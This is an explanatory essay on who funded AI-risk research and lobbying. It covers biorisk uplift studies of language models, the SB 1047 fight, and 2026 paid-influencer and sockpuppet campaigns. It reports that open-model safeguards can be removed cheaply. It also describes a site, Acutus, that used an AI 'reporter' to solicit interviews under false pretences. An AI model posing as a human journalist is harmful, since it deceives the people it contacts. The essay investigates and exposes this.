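| Jonas Sandbrink | Wrote the overview of AI and biological misuse | $77,000 |
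| Center for AI Safety | Cited the classroom exercise in a paper on catastrophic risks | At least $4 million |
| GovAI | Published the policy paper | At least $5 million |

The writer put the total at "at least tens of millions of dollars", although the sums in the essay come to about $11 million. Most of these were grants to whole organisations, which spend money on many things. The classroom paper's acknowledgements list no funder. The hackathon paper is the clearest case, because Gopal and colleagues stated that Open Philanthropy had funded it.

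1a3orn offered two explanations. Open Philanthropy might have sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous, funded experiments that couldn't answer the question because of an oversight, and then watched policy writers overstate the results. Or it "got what they paid for", research just good enough to footnote in support of a ban it already wanted. 1a3orn allowed that the truth might lie between the two but doubted that anyone was effectively directing this research toward finding the truth.

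The strongest part of this argument is about the design of the experiments, and it would apply even if Meta had paid for them. An experiment is evidence for a conclusion only if it could have come out the other way. Neither the classroom exercise nor the hackathon had a search-only group, so neither could have shown that language models add nothing to what people can find on the internet, even if that were true.

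No document supports either explanation. 1a3orn produced no grant agreement in which Open Philanthropy asked for a particular result, and no sign that it had seen the papers before publication. The pattern in the table would also appear if a funder supported most of the people working on a small subject, as Open Philanthropy did with AI safety.

### What the authors and other grantees replied

An author of the hackathon paper replied in the comments under 1a3orn's essay and conceded its main point, that without a comparison group limited to Google, the paper did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The author wrote that such a group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that the team had discussed one beforehand but decided against it "for various reasons". The author stood by the claim about future models, which the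 author expected to make fewer mistakes and serve as cheap expert tutors. The author also suggested that people who were sure language models would not help attackers should say whether they would bet that the models would have almost no effect on ordinary biology research in the next three to ten years.

The same author said the team ran an experiment, even though its real claim was about the future, because policy audiences often did not see how a model could help a non-expert and would have found a bare statement from specialists less clear. This explanation partly supports 1a3orn, since it suggests that one purpose of the hackathon was to illustrate something the team already believed.

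Other commenters said the essay had misdescribed the papers it criticized. Seger and colleagues had written in a footnote that they were not claiming existing models were too risky and were making no predictions about the next generation. 1a3orn agreed that the essay had paid too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but also quoted an earlier passage in which Seger and colleagues called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to pose specific extreme risks. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and legislators would probably remember the warning better than the footnote.

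The hackathon team had also proposed liability and insurance rather than a ban. 1a3orn thought this would differ little from a ban in practice, because hardly anyone would have released open-source software in 1995 if the government had required catastrophe insurance for it. A commenter who supported the proposal replied that insurers would charge little for a demonstrably harmless model.

A commenter who worked at SecureBio, and who disclosed Open Philanthropy funding, offered a different defence, arguing that the published papers understate researchers' reasons because people who study biological risk often have evidence they think would be dangerous to publish. The commenter admitted that this makes it hard for outsiders, since a researcher could have misread the secret evidence. 1a3orn replied that anyone who wants a law passed on the basis of secret information should be beyond reproach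 in reasoning and funding, and should pay trusted opponents to work with them on the evidence.

Only one grantee's employee described how Open Philanthropy behaved. This person had spent a year and a half at a research organisation that it funded and had never heard of it asking for work on a specific subject, apart from one project of case studies on safety standards. The employee guessed that it had not asked anyone to study open models and biological risk. Even if that guess is right, Open Philanthropy could have influenced the research by funding people who already shared its concerns.

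The employee also pointed out that the researcher who had found that knowledge was not the main obstacle worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy had funded. This counts against the idea that the funder supported only alarming work. But funding an institute is not the same as funding a particular paper, and the same caution applies to most of the grants in 1a3orn's list.

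Another commenter agreed that the evidence was poor but blamed the field's habits more than its funder. In this commenter's account, AI specialists felt that biology was outside their subject, so they accepted the headline results without checking them. The commenter admitted to having done some of this. If that explanation is right, the papers would have been cited in much the same way whoever had paid for them.

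### Controlled experiments since 2023

RAND, a large grantee of Open Philanthropy, was already preparing a study with the missing comparison, and the hackathon author had said it might clarify the risk. RAND published the results in January 2024, three months after the essay. Some teams planned a biological attack using only the internet, while others also had a language model, and RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were. The result did not help the case for restricting open models. RAND's grants do not establish that Open Philanthropy paid for this study.

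A written plan does not show whether someone could carry it out. That went untested until *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). Most of the team worked at Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked independently on five basic tasks over eight weeks. Together, the tasks imitated the process of making a virus, using harmless materials.

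The study randomly assigned 76 people to a group with internet access and 77 to a group that could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous questions and answers, were off. Although the models were all closed, participants were therefore in roughly the position of someone using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The team registered its main measure in advance, and the scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The study used the design that 1a3orn had asked for, but in a laboratory rather than on a computer.

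The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 in the internet group did so (6.6 percent) and four of the 77 in the model group (5.2 percent), a difference easily explained by chance. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

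The trial was too small to show that the fears of 2023 were baseless, though some opponents of AI safety rules might read the result that way. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The team noted in its summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result.

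They also pooled the five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that a model made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean the model hindered novices, to 2.62 times. A very large benefit from the models of mid-2025 is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible. People in the model group also tended to get further through each procedure, even when they did not finish.

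Models have advanced since the trial. Hong and colleagues' examples of strong performance on knowledge tests include the February 2026 system cards (developers' reports on a new model's abilities and risks) for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They warned that such scores may overstate how much a model helps in a real laboratory. They also warned against using their own trial to estimate the worst that the newest models could do, since users will get better at asking questions and developers will build better tools around the models.

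### Who paid for the trial, and who helped

The trial's funders were the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Sentinel Bio, which makes biosecurity grants; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Open Philanthropy did not fund it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board, which was consulted on the design and had to authorise publication. Hong and colleagues declared no competing interests and wrote that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

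It is not obvious which result the companies behind the Forum would have preferred. Finding no significant effect suggests that their products are less dangerous than people feared, but it also weakens the case for the restrictions on open-weight competitors that, according to the capture theory, these companies want.

The trial is more relevant to the charge against Open Philanthropy because of who worked on it. Hong and colleagues thanked four SecureBio staff members for help with the design and operations. Lennart Justen, a co-author of the hackathon paper, sat on the committee that decided which participants had followed the rules closely enough to be included in a secondary analysis. The committee did not know who had been in which group. Anjali Gopal, the hackathon paper's lead author, who had moved to Anthropic, also helped. 1a3orn had suspected this circle of wanting only one answer,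 but two years later several of its members helped with an experiment that could have embarrassed them and to some extent did.

GovAI, which published the policy paper that the essay criticized, lists *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* among the research on its website. Three of the SecureBio staff members also co-wrote *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, which compared novices using language models with novices limited to the internet, this time on computer-based tasks. By then SecureBio's researchers had adopted the internet-only comparison group whose absence drew the criticism in 2023.

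Grantees of Open Philanthropy, most clearly RAND, did publish or help to publish findings against the interest that 1a3orn attributed to the funder, and such findings are harder to dismiss as bought. They do not fix the flaws in the 2023 papers, which influenced policy debates before anyone had run the proper comparison. But Open Philanthropy was unlikely to have been paying for a fixed conclusion, because organisations and people it had supported kept working on the question with better methods and reported answers that were inconvenient for advocates of restriction.

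Some evidence suggests that the results changed minds. One of the trial's senior authors wrote in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, that the outcome had surprised most specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) and had led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reported that forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's predictions.

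The trial cost $1.9 million, but according to the METR post, a shortage of skilled staff did more than a shortage of money to keep anyone from running one earlier. A search-only group at the hackathon would have needed only more volunteers and an afternoon.

Its author did not conclude that releasing weights is safe. The post recommends large trials about twice a year, to check the quick tests that companies run before each release. The author warned that this plan would not work for releases that a developer cannot reverse, and open weights are the clearest example. A developer would have to wait for a trial's result before releasing the weights, and the 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year.

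## California's SB 1047, 2024

On 7 February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill brought to the California legislature the worry that nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model. It called for testing before release and imposed liability for disasters, but required no licence. Critics soon attacked the bill's sponsors over their donors and investments. Supporters replied that investment firms were frightening startup founders with false claims about the bill.

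### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to developers of "covered models", which took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, at a computing cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. A state agency could change the numbers of operations from 2027, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, an open letter to two investment firms that opposed him, Wiener (2024) wrote that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations by July 2024.

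The bill required a developer, before training began, to protect the model from theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for dangers and handle them. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms were disasters such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The bill also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

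The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion is close to the substitution principle 1a3orn had proposed the year before.

The attorney general could seek penalties if a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, so the maximum was $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million. For later violations, the limit was 30 percent. Courts could also award damages.

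### Shutdown and modified copies

On 1 July, Wiener wrote that the shutdown duty covered only models within the developer's control and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear". He was answering the objection that developers of open-weight models couldn't comply, because they can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, raised the same objection in August, claiming that this "kill switch" would kill open-source AI, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024).

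The June wording of the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The condition about control applied only to derivatives, which included copies and modified versions, and not to the covered model itself. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed this out in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. Brookings, though critical of the bill's opponents, also found the wording ambiguous, partly because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative too.

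Later that month, legislators also added "controlled by a developer" to the first half of the clause, so Li's claim was defensible when she made it but wrong by the time the bill passed.

Open-model developers also feared being held responsible for what others did to their models. According to Brookings, the 16 May version of the bill let someone alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over liability for it. The June version treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model on a large enough scale as the developer of a new one, and the August version added the $10 million minimum. Below that minimum, the original developer kept its duty of reasonable care.

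That duty was still harder to meet for open-weight models than for closed ones. Developers had to test what modified versions of a model could do, including versions with the safeguards removed. Brookings reported that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that releasing the weights of a dangerous model was not reasonable care, whereas a closed developer could point to its monitoring of users. The bill could have effectively banned the open release of models that were dangerous without their safeguards, though it did not ban open weights outright. Brookings added that this mattered only to the extent that existing negligence law did not already require the same care.

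The final text also had an apparent drafting error. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded the cheap fine-tuning that removes safeguards, although developers still had to explain how their tests addressed it.

### The vote and the veto

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the amendments 30 to 9 the next day, according to the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

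In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to a threshold based on cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, while the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" when a large system performed them. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not mention open weights, shutdown or prison. Taken at face value, his first objection implies that rules should also cover smaller developers, which investors in startups especially wanted to avoid.

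Newsom's published reasons for the veto may not have been his only ones. When he announced it, he said he was working with Li and other researchers and industry leaders, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

### The charge against the sponsors

In California, outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and campaign for it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth group. The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations that had cited the MIT classroom exercise on pandemic viruses.

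On 19 July 2024 the news site Pirate Wires (2024) published the best-known version of the charge, Gorrell's (2024) *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*. Gorrell reported that the Center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy and that its director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that had launched publicly that Tuesday. Gray Swan sold AI safety tools, and Gorrell thought they seemed well suited to providing the kind of audit data the bill would require.

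The Action Fund's influence on the bill is documented, whereas critics had to infer that of the Horizon fellows. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the Action Fund as a sponsor, and Gorrell wrote that it had helped with the drafting. The funding record is less complete. Open Philanthropy's grants went to the Center, and Gorrell's figure does not show how much, if any, reached the lobbying arm. Wiener made the first approach. The Action Fund's senior policy counsel said that the Center had set up the fund "partially" because Wiener had contacted them.

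Hendrycks did have a conflict of interest, because he led the nonprofit whose lobbying arm was sponsoring a bill with compulsory audits and owned part of a company that might sell to the firms being audited. Gray Swan (2024) responded on 25 July, six days after the article, by announcing that Hendrycks would divest "his entire financial stake" and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity, to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. The company said that it took no position on SB 1047 and would never be a compliance auditor. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a blog post sympathetic to the sponsors, valued the equity he gave up at about $20 million.

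The bill required only developers of covered models to hire an independent auditor, whereas Fortune (2024) described critics as objecting that it would make companies use auditing tools. The market for these audits would have been small, although the auditors might have bought testing tools. The audit clause stayed in the bill after Hendrycks announced that he would give up his shares, and the start date for audits moved from 2028 in the June version to 2026 in the final one. If he had supported the clause because of his shares, he would have had no reason to keep supporting it once he gave them up.

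Hendrycks kept his unpaid role at Gray Swan and a role at Elon Musk's xAI, an OpenAI competitor. According to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, he said he held no equity in xAI and took a salary of $1 a year.

### The charge against the opponents

Andreessen Horowitz led the campaign against the bill through podcasts, social media posts and an open letter in June, which said that the bill would "stifle open-source AI". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that the firm had also launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, wrote its own letter, which more than 140 technology companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Reuters reported, in a story that ThePrint carried, that Google and Meta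 had sent Wiener letters of concern. Meta said that the bill could make California a bad place to develop AI.

These firms stood to gain from defeating the bill, but most campaigned under their own names, so the campaign was not astroturf in the strict sense. In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz said it managed funds with holdings in nearly 100 AI companies and was a leading investor in open-source developers. It is less clear whether the form letters were astroturf, because a legislator who received one from a constituent could not tell that an investment firm had drafted it. But Wiener's letter of 1 July mentioned the website, so its sponsor was publicly known by then.

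Trade associations are less transparent than companies. The Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and six other groups signed a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* reproduces the letter, but readers cannot tell from the signatures alone which companies fund each group.

The more serious charge is that the firms used their standing with founders to spread false claims. The founders who signed Y Combinator's letter may have sincerely believed they could go to prison, which would make them the Baptists in Yandle's model.

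Supporters also objected to critics who looked independent but had financial ties to the campaign. Li is the best-known example. Andreessen Horowitz was an investor in World Labs, a startup she co-founded that year. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) described her as the "godmother of AI" and set her against two "godfathers", Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who supported the bill. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation".

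Li's tie to Andreessen Horowitz is a conflict of interest much like Hendrycks's, except that he gave up his shares and she went on running her company. It does not show that the firm asked her to write anything or that she would otherwise have supported the bill. Many open-source developers shared her objection to the shutdown clause, which legislators changed. Readers still had reason to want to know about the investment when judging her claims that were harder to check, such as that the bill would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs".

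Other critics had no obvious link to the campaign. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, published a letter on 8 August arguing that the law should allocate responsibility proportionately. House Science Committee Democrats wrote to the Assembly's speaker later that month. They acknowledged the amendments but still objected, partly because they thought openness promotes competition and gives small firms access to markets.

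### Who acted against their interest

Two simple theories of profit predict different positions on the bill. If companies only want to avoid costs, every company likely to train a covered model would oppose it. If closed laboratories want rules that burden their open competitors, as the capture charge holds, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would support it and Meta would oppose it.

| Who | If they wanted to avoid costs | If they wanted to burden open rivals | What they did |
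|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oppose | Support | Opposed |
| Google | Oppose | Support | Opposed |
| Meta | Oppose | Oppose | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Oppose | Support | Refused support in July, cautiously favourable in August |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | Oppose | Support | Cautiously supported |

The motive of avoiding costs explains three of the five positions, and the motive of burdening rivals explains at most three, so neither theory explains the positions well. Meta's opposition fits both theories, so it does little to distinguish them.

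OpenAI's position is the hardest to reconcile with the capture charge. It sold closed models and its chief executive had asked Congress in 2023 to require licences, yet it opposed a milder bill in its home state. It argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would create legal uncertainty. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to a copy of his press release on Longterm Wiki. OpenAI may have sincerely preferred federal law, but in 2024 that preference placed no burden on it, because Congress had passed no such law and showed little sign of doing so.

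In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as written. It asked legislators to remove a planned state agency for powerful models, a rule on uniform prices, all mention of perjury and most of the state's power to act before harm had occurred. Legislators adopted many of these requests, and Brookings judged that the limit on lawsuits before harm "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh" its costs, but that it was not certain. Anthropic had asked for lighter rules for every company, which it would hardly have done if it wanted to raise its competitors' costs.

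But the bill would have added little to Anthropic's costs, because the company already had a safety policy of the kind required. It told Newsom that some companies still had none. It also asked that developers share liability for a catastrophe even when someone else had misused the model, if the developer's safety plan had fallen short. Anthropic called this the core of its proposal. It argued that courts don't blame laptop makers for terrorists' plans because the makers can't prevent them, whereas developers can train an AI system to refuse to help. That argument is weakest for open weights, since users can undo the training. The liability proposal matched Anthropic's commercial interest, whatever its reasons for making it.

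The dispute between Anthropic and the bill's sponsors is also evidence against a single, coordinated donor network. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, yet in July Anthropic was refusing to support the bill that the Center's lobbying arm had sponsored.

The bill would have covered xAI if it trained a large enough model, so Musk's support went against the company's interest in avoiding costs. It may still have suited him, because he was in open conflict with OpenAI and rules that slowed the leading companies could help a newcomer. Another possible explanation is that Hendrycks, his safety adviser at xAI, had persuaded him. Imbue, a smaller developer that expected it might one day train a covered model, made a clearer statement against its own interest. In a letter quoted on the supporters' page *Support for SB 1047*, Imbue said that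 the bill struck "an appropriate balance".

Andreessen Horowitz's position is easier to predict. The bill placed no duties on most of the companies it had invested in, but some of them could have lost a cheap source of AI models if Meta had become more cautious about releasing Llama.

### Claims that anyone could check

Much of the argument was about what the bill contained, and a speaker's funding does not affect whether those claims are true. Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". In early summer the bill did require companies to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury in California means wilfully stating something one knows to be false, so a developer would not have committed it merely by failing to foresee a misuse.

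Andreessen Horowitz claimed more narrowly that the bill would impose criminal liability "in some cases", which was true at the time. The firm worried that executives would have to swear to guesses about risks and might face charges for omitting one. The final bill kept the compliance statement but dropped the penalty of perjury, so neither claim was true by the end of August.

The firm's argument about startups was worse. It wrote that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way". The bill did cover modified copies, but its duties fell on developers, and the definition of a developer required training or fine-tuning on an enormous scale. The firm also said that three existing models already exceeded the 3 × 10^25 threshold, but it was counting models trained from scratch, and that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. It also compared the bill with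 export controls from the 1990s that would now cover a smartphone. Those controls depended only on computing speed, whereas the bill's main definition also had the $100 million minimum, which would keep small firms exempt as computing got cheaper. The comparison was fairer for fine-tuning, which had no minimum cost until later in August.

Critics also often claimed that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology called the required confidence "virtually impossible", according to Brookings. The bill at that time required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty. Legislators later replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", a standard courts have long used.

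Wiener also made mistakes. He told the investors that the bill did not cover startups, but it had no exemption for them, and a startup that spent more than $100 million on computing for a single model would have had the same duties as Google. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, but according to the Assembly committee's analysis, the June version also allowed suits over lesser harm and imminent threats. Anthropic pointed out to Newsom that even after the August amendments, the attorney general could ask a court for an order before any harm occurred. Brookings overlooked this power when it wrote that the state could sue only over actual or imminent harm.

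Wiener also said that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz replied that nothing in the bill required a link to the state, and the final definition of a developer contains no such condition. The text does not settle whether a court would have read one into the bill, whether companies would have left California, or how a jury would have judged the release of a powerful open-weight model. Answers to these questions are predictions, so it is reasonable to ask what the people making them stand to gain.

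According to *Lies and deception*, a critique of Andreessen Horowitz's campaign, Representative Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill partly because of false claims by Li and several members of the House. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other representatives in its letter against the bill.

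## Paid influencers and unnamed donors, 2026

Andreessen Horowitz fought SB 1047 mostly under its own name. Two years later the firm was one of the main backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Leading the Future names its donors, but its sister organisation, the 501(c)(4) nonprofit Build American AI, does not. According to Common Dreams, Build American AI opposes state AI laws and has urged Congress to adopt a White House framework from March 2026 that would override them. Most of the evidence for the astroturf charge in 2026 concerns these two groups and their contractors.

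### The offer of $5,000 a video

In a May 2026 WIRED article, Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid influencers in politics, described Build American AI's social media campaign. Marketing agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video about the threat from China's technological rise. A staff member at SM4, the agency that ran the campaign, told Lorenz that the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans. The campaign had also offered Lorenz money, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

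The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of her article, describes two phases of the campaign. In the first, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. One of them, Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million followers, posted on Instagram on 1 April that the country should invest in its own technology to keep its lead and create jobs. The second phase was about China. A sample script had the paid creator claim to have just learned that China was trying hard to overtake the United States in AI. The creator would then warn that, if China succeeded, it might get their and their children's personal data and take jobs that belonged in America. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* lists national security as a third theme.

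Strahle's post was labeled as an advertisement, but the label did not name the advertiser. When The Insider later checked the post, the text had changed to include a line about being proud to work with Build American AI. US law places few requirements on such a campaign. The Federal Trade Commission expects people paid to endorse a product to disclose the payment, but a message about competition with China doesn't sell a product. Election law mainly covers advertising about candidates, and the sample script mentioned none.

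Sponsored advocacy becomes astroturf when the people who see the message can't tell who is behind it. Strahle's edited post passes that test, regardless of how much she knows about AI. The original version passed only in part, because her followers knew that somebody had paid but not what the payer wanted. An unlabelled paid post fails, and a post by a person who does not exist is worse, because even a suspicious reader has nobody to ask.

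Naming the nonprofit is only a partial answer, because Build American AI does not publish a list of its donors and few viewers will know who they are. It had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025, according to federal records cited in Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Nobody outside the organisation knows whether companies or executives also gave directly.

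The same article examined Build American AI's claim to have more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. The group had collected most of them through advertisements on Google and Meta, which had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by early March, or a little over a dollar a name. Some of the advertisements asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China". Others called for Congress to act or for a national standard, and someone worried about AI might take these as calls for stricter rules. Transformer found no detailed proposal for such a standard. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, called the list "vaporware".

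The supporters are apparently real, and Build American AI presented the list as its own, so this is not astroturf in the strict sense. But "grassroots" is a poor description of people whose only known act was to fill in a form under an advertisement. Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, used the same method earlier, citing its membership to persuade politicians that a crypto vote existed. Many people credit that strategy to Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.

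### An invented reporter

Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice. In April 2026 he received an email from a reporter named Michael Chen, asking for comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a publication called The Wire by Acutus. Chen wrote from a generic address and offered only a written interview. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, which Tom's Hardware describes as an AI safety nonprofit.

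Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly software. Acutus had launched on 29 December 2025 and had published 94 articles without bylines or named editors, while describing its work as independent reporting. A commercial AI detector classified 69 percent of the articles as entirely machine-written and another 28 percent as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but Johnston had better evidence in the site's code, which any visitor could read. The code included a button for generating a story draft, a field for background information "for the AI to use" and a place to suggest questions for an "AI interviewer".

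The site also exposed its editing records. An automated reviewer checked each article, and someone then dealt with the problems it flagged. The median time from the first correction to the last was 44 seconds. The reviewer marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and Acutus published them anyway. At least one person gave Acutus an interview in good faith: Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, who wrote that he had been pleased to talk to what he took to be a group of independent journalists.

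Johnston's case that Acutus was deceptive is very strong, but his case about who paid for it relied on several weaker steps. Almost nobody had shared the site's articles on X, but Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had posted one and reposted another. Acutus covered subjects that mattered to Novus's clients and quoted Hynes without disclosing any connection. The client list on Novus's website included Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive had co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. Johnston suspected that the super PAC was using Acutus and wrote that it "may be" doing so.

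Only about 15 percent of the articles in his own evidence were about AI. Others promoted the interests of drug companies, the cryptocurrency industry, estate agents and several Republican Senate candidates. Another possible reading is that the articles came from a tool a public relations firm used for many customers, and that AI policy may have been a small part of the business.

Leading the Future replied on X that it had not known about the platform until it saw the article. "It appears that a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", the super PAC wrote, adding that it had ended its work with the vendor. It thus confirmed Johnston's guess that someone working for it had used Acutus, but denied having known. The published reply did not name the vendor or specify which articles the vendor had arranged. A client can honestly be unaware of what a contractor does, but long chains of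 contractors also make it easy for a client to avoid knowing.

Futurism's Frank Landymore called the site's links to OpenAI "circumstantial yet eyebrow-raising", which is fair. OpenAI did not reply to him. Other accounts went further than the evidence. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* attributed the smears to the AI companies. Obsolete later wrote that Johnston had caught Build American AI paying the contractor, but Johnston's article documented no payment, and the public reply came from the super PAC.

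### Two anonymous accounts

The claim about the accounts on X is more serious and less well supported. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston linked people around Leading the Future to an account named "Doomers are dumb". (A sockpuppet is an account whose owner pretends to be someone else.) The account appeared in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers in Nevada, and at first posted ordinary jokes. In October, around the time Build American AI began campaigning in public, it started posting about AI and arguing with another account, "Jonathan Doomer", also known as "John Doomer", who claimed to have quit his job to warn people about the technology. Both accounts began posting about AI on the same day.

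"Doomers are dumb" mocked critics of the industry with offensive memes. Jonathan Doomer appeared to side with the critics and was more alarming. According to passages quoted by Obsolete, one of his posts answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". The post appeared two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman, and people associated with the super PAC later blamed such language for the attacks on Altman.

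If the same people ran both accounts, they invented a violent opponent to discredit real ones, which would be a worse deception than hiding a sponsor. The shared starting date is good evidence that the accounts were connected to each other. It is weaker evidence that Build American AI paid for them, because a supporter acting alone could have created two quarrelling characters when the subject became popular. The ten-day gap in July proves little, since the first account did not post about AI until October.

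Tech Oversight Project's newsletter *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* reported that almost all the amplification of the posts came from affiliates of Leading the Future, including its leader, Josh Vlasto, and from the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon. Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the large technology companies. The sharing suggests that these people knew of the accounts and liked them, but people also share memes they had no part in making. The newsletter's headline presents the funding as fact, whereas Lorenz and Johnston describe the super PAC as "linked" to the accounts. Leading the Future's statement about a vendor does not settle the matter either way, because it concerned Acutus and came weeks earlier.

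### Whose money it was

The links between the money and these messages differ a good deal in strength.

| Link | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future funded Build American AI | Documented | Federal records |
| Build American AI paid influencers through SM4 | Documented | An SM4 staff member, creators who received offers, and Strahle's edited post |
| A vendor of Leading the Future used Acutus | Documented | The super PAC's own statement |
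| Leading the Future knew about Acutus | Denied | No published evidence that it knew |
| Novus ran Acutus | Inferred | Hynes's posts and the overlap with his clients |
| Build American AI or its contractors ran the two X accounts | Inferred | Dates and the people who shared the posts |
| OpenAI, as a company, funded either group | Denied | One contrary text message from Build American AI's director |

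OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with either group and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". But its president, Greg Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI says he and his wife Anna gave it in a personal capacity. Lehane told WIRED that he had helped to set up the super PAC but took no part in its daily decisions. According to Obsolete, Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter in June. OpenAI again denied this.

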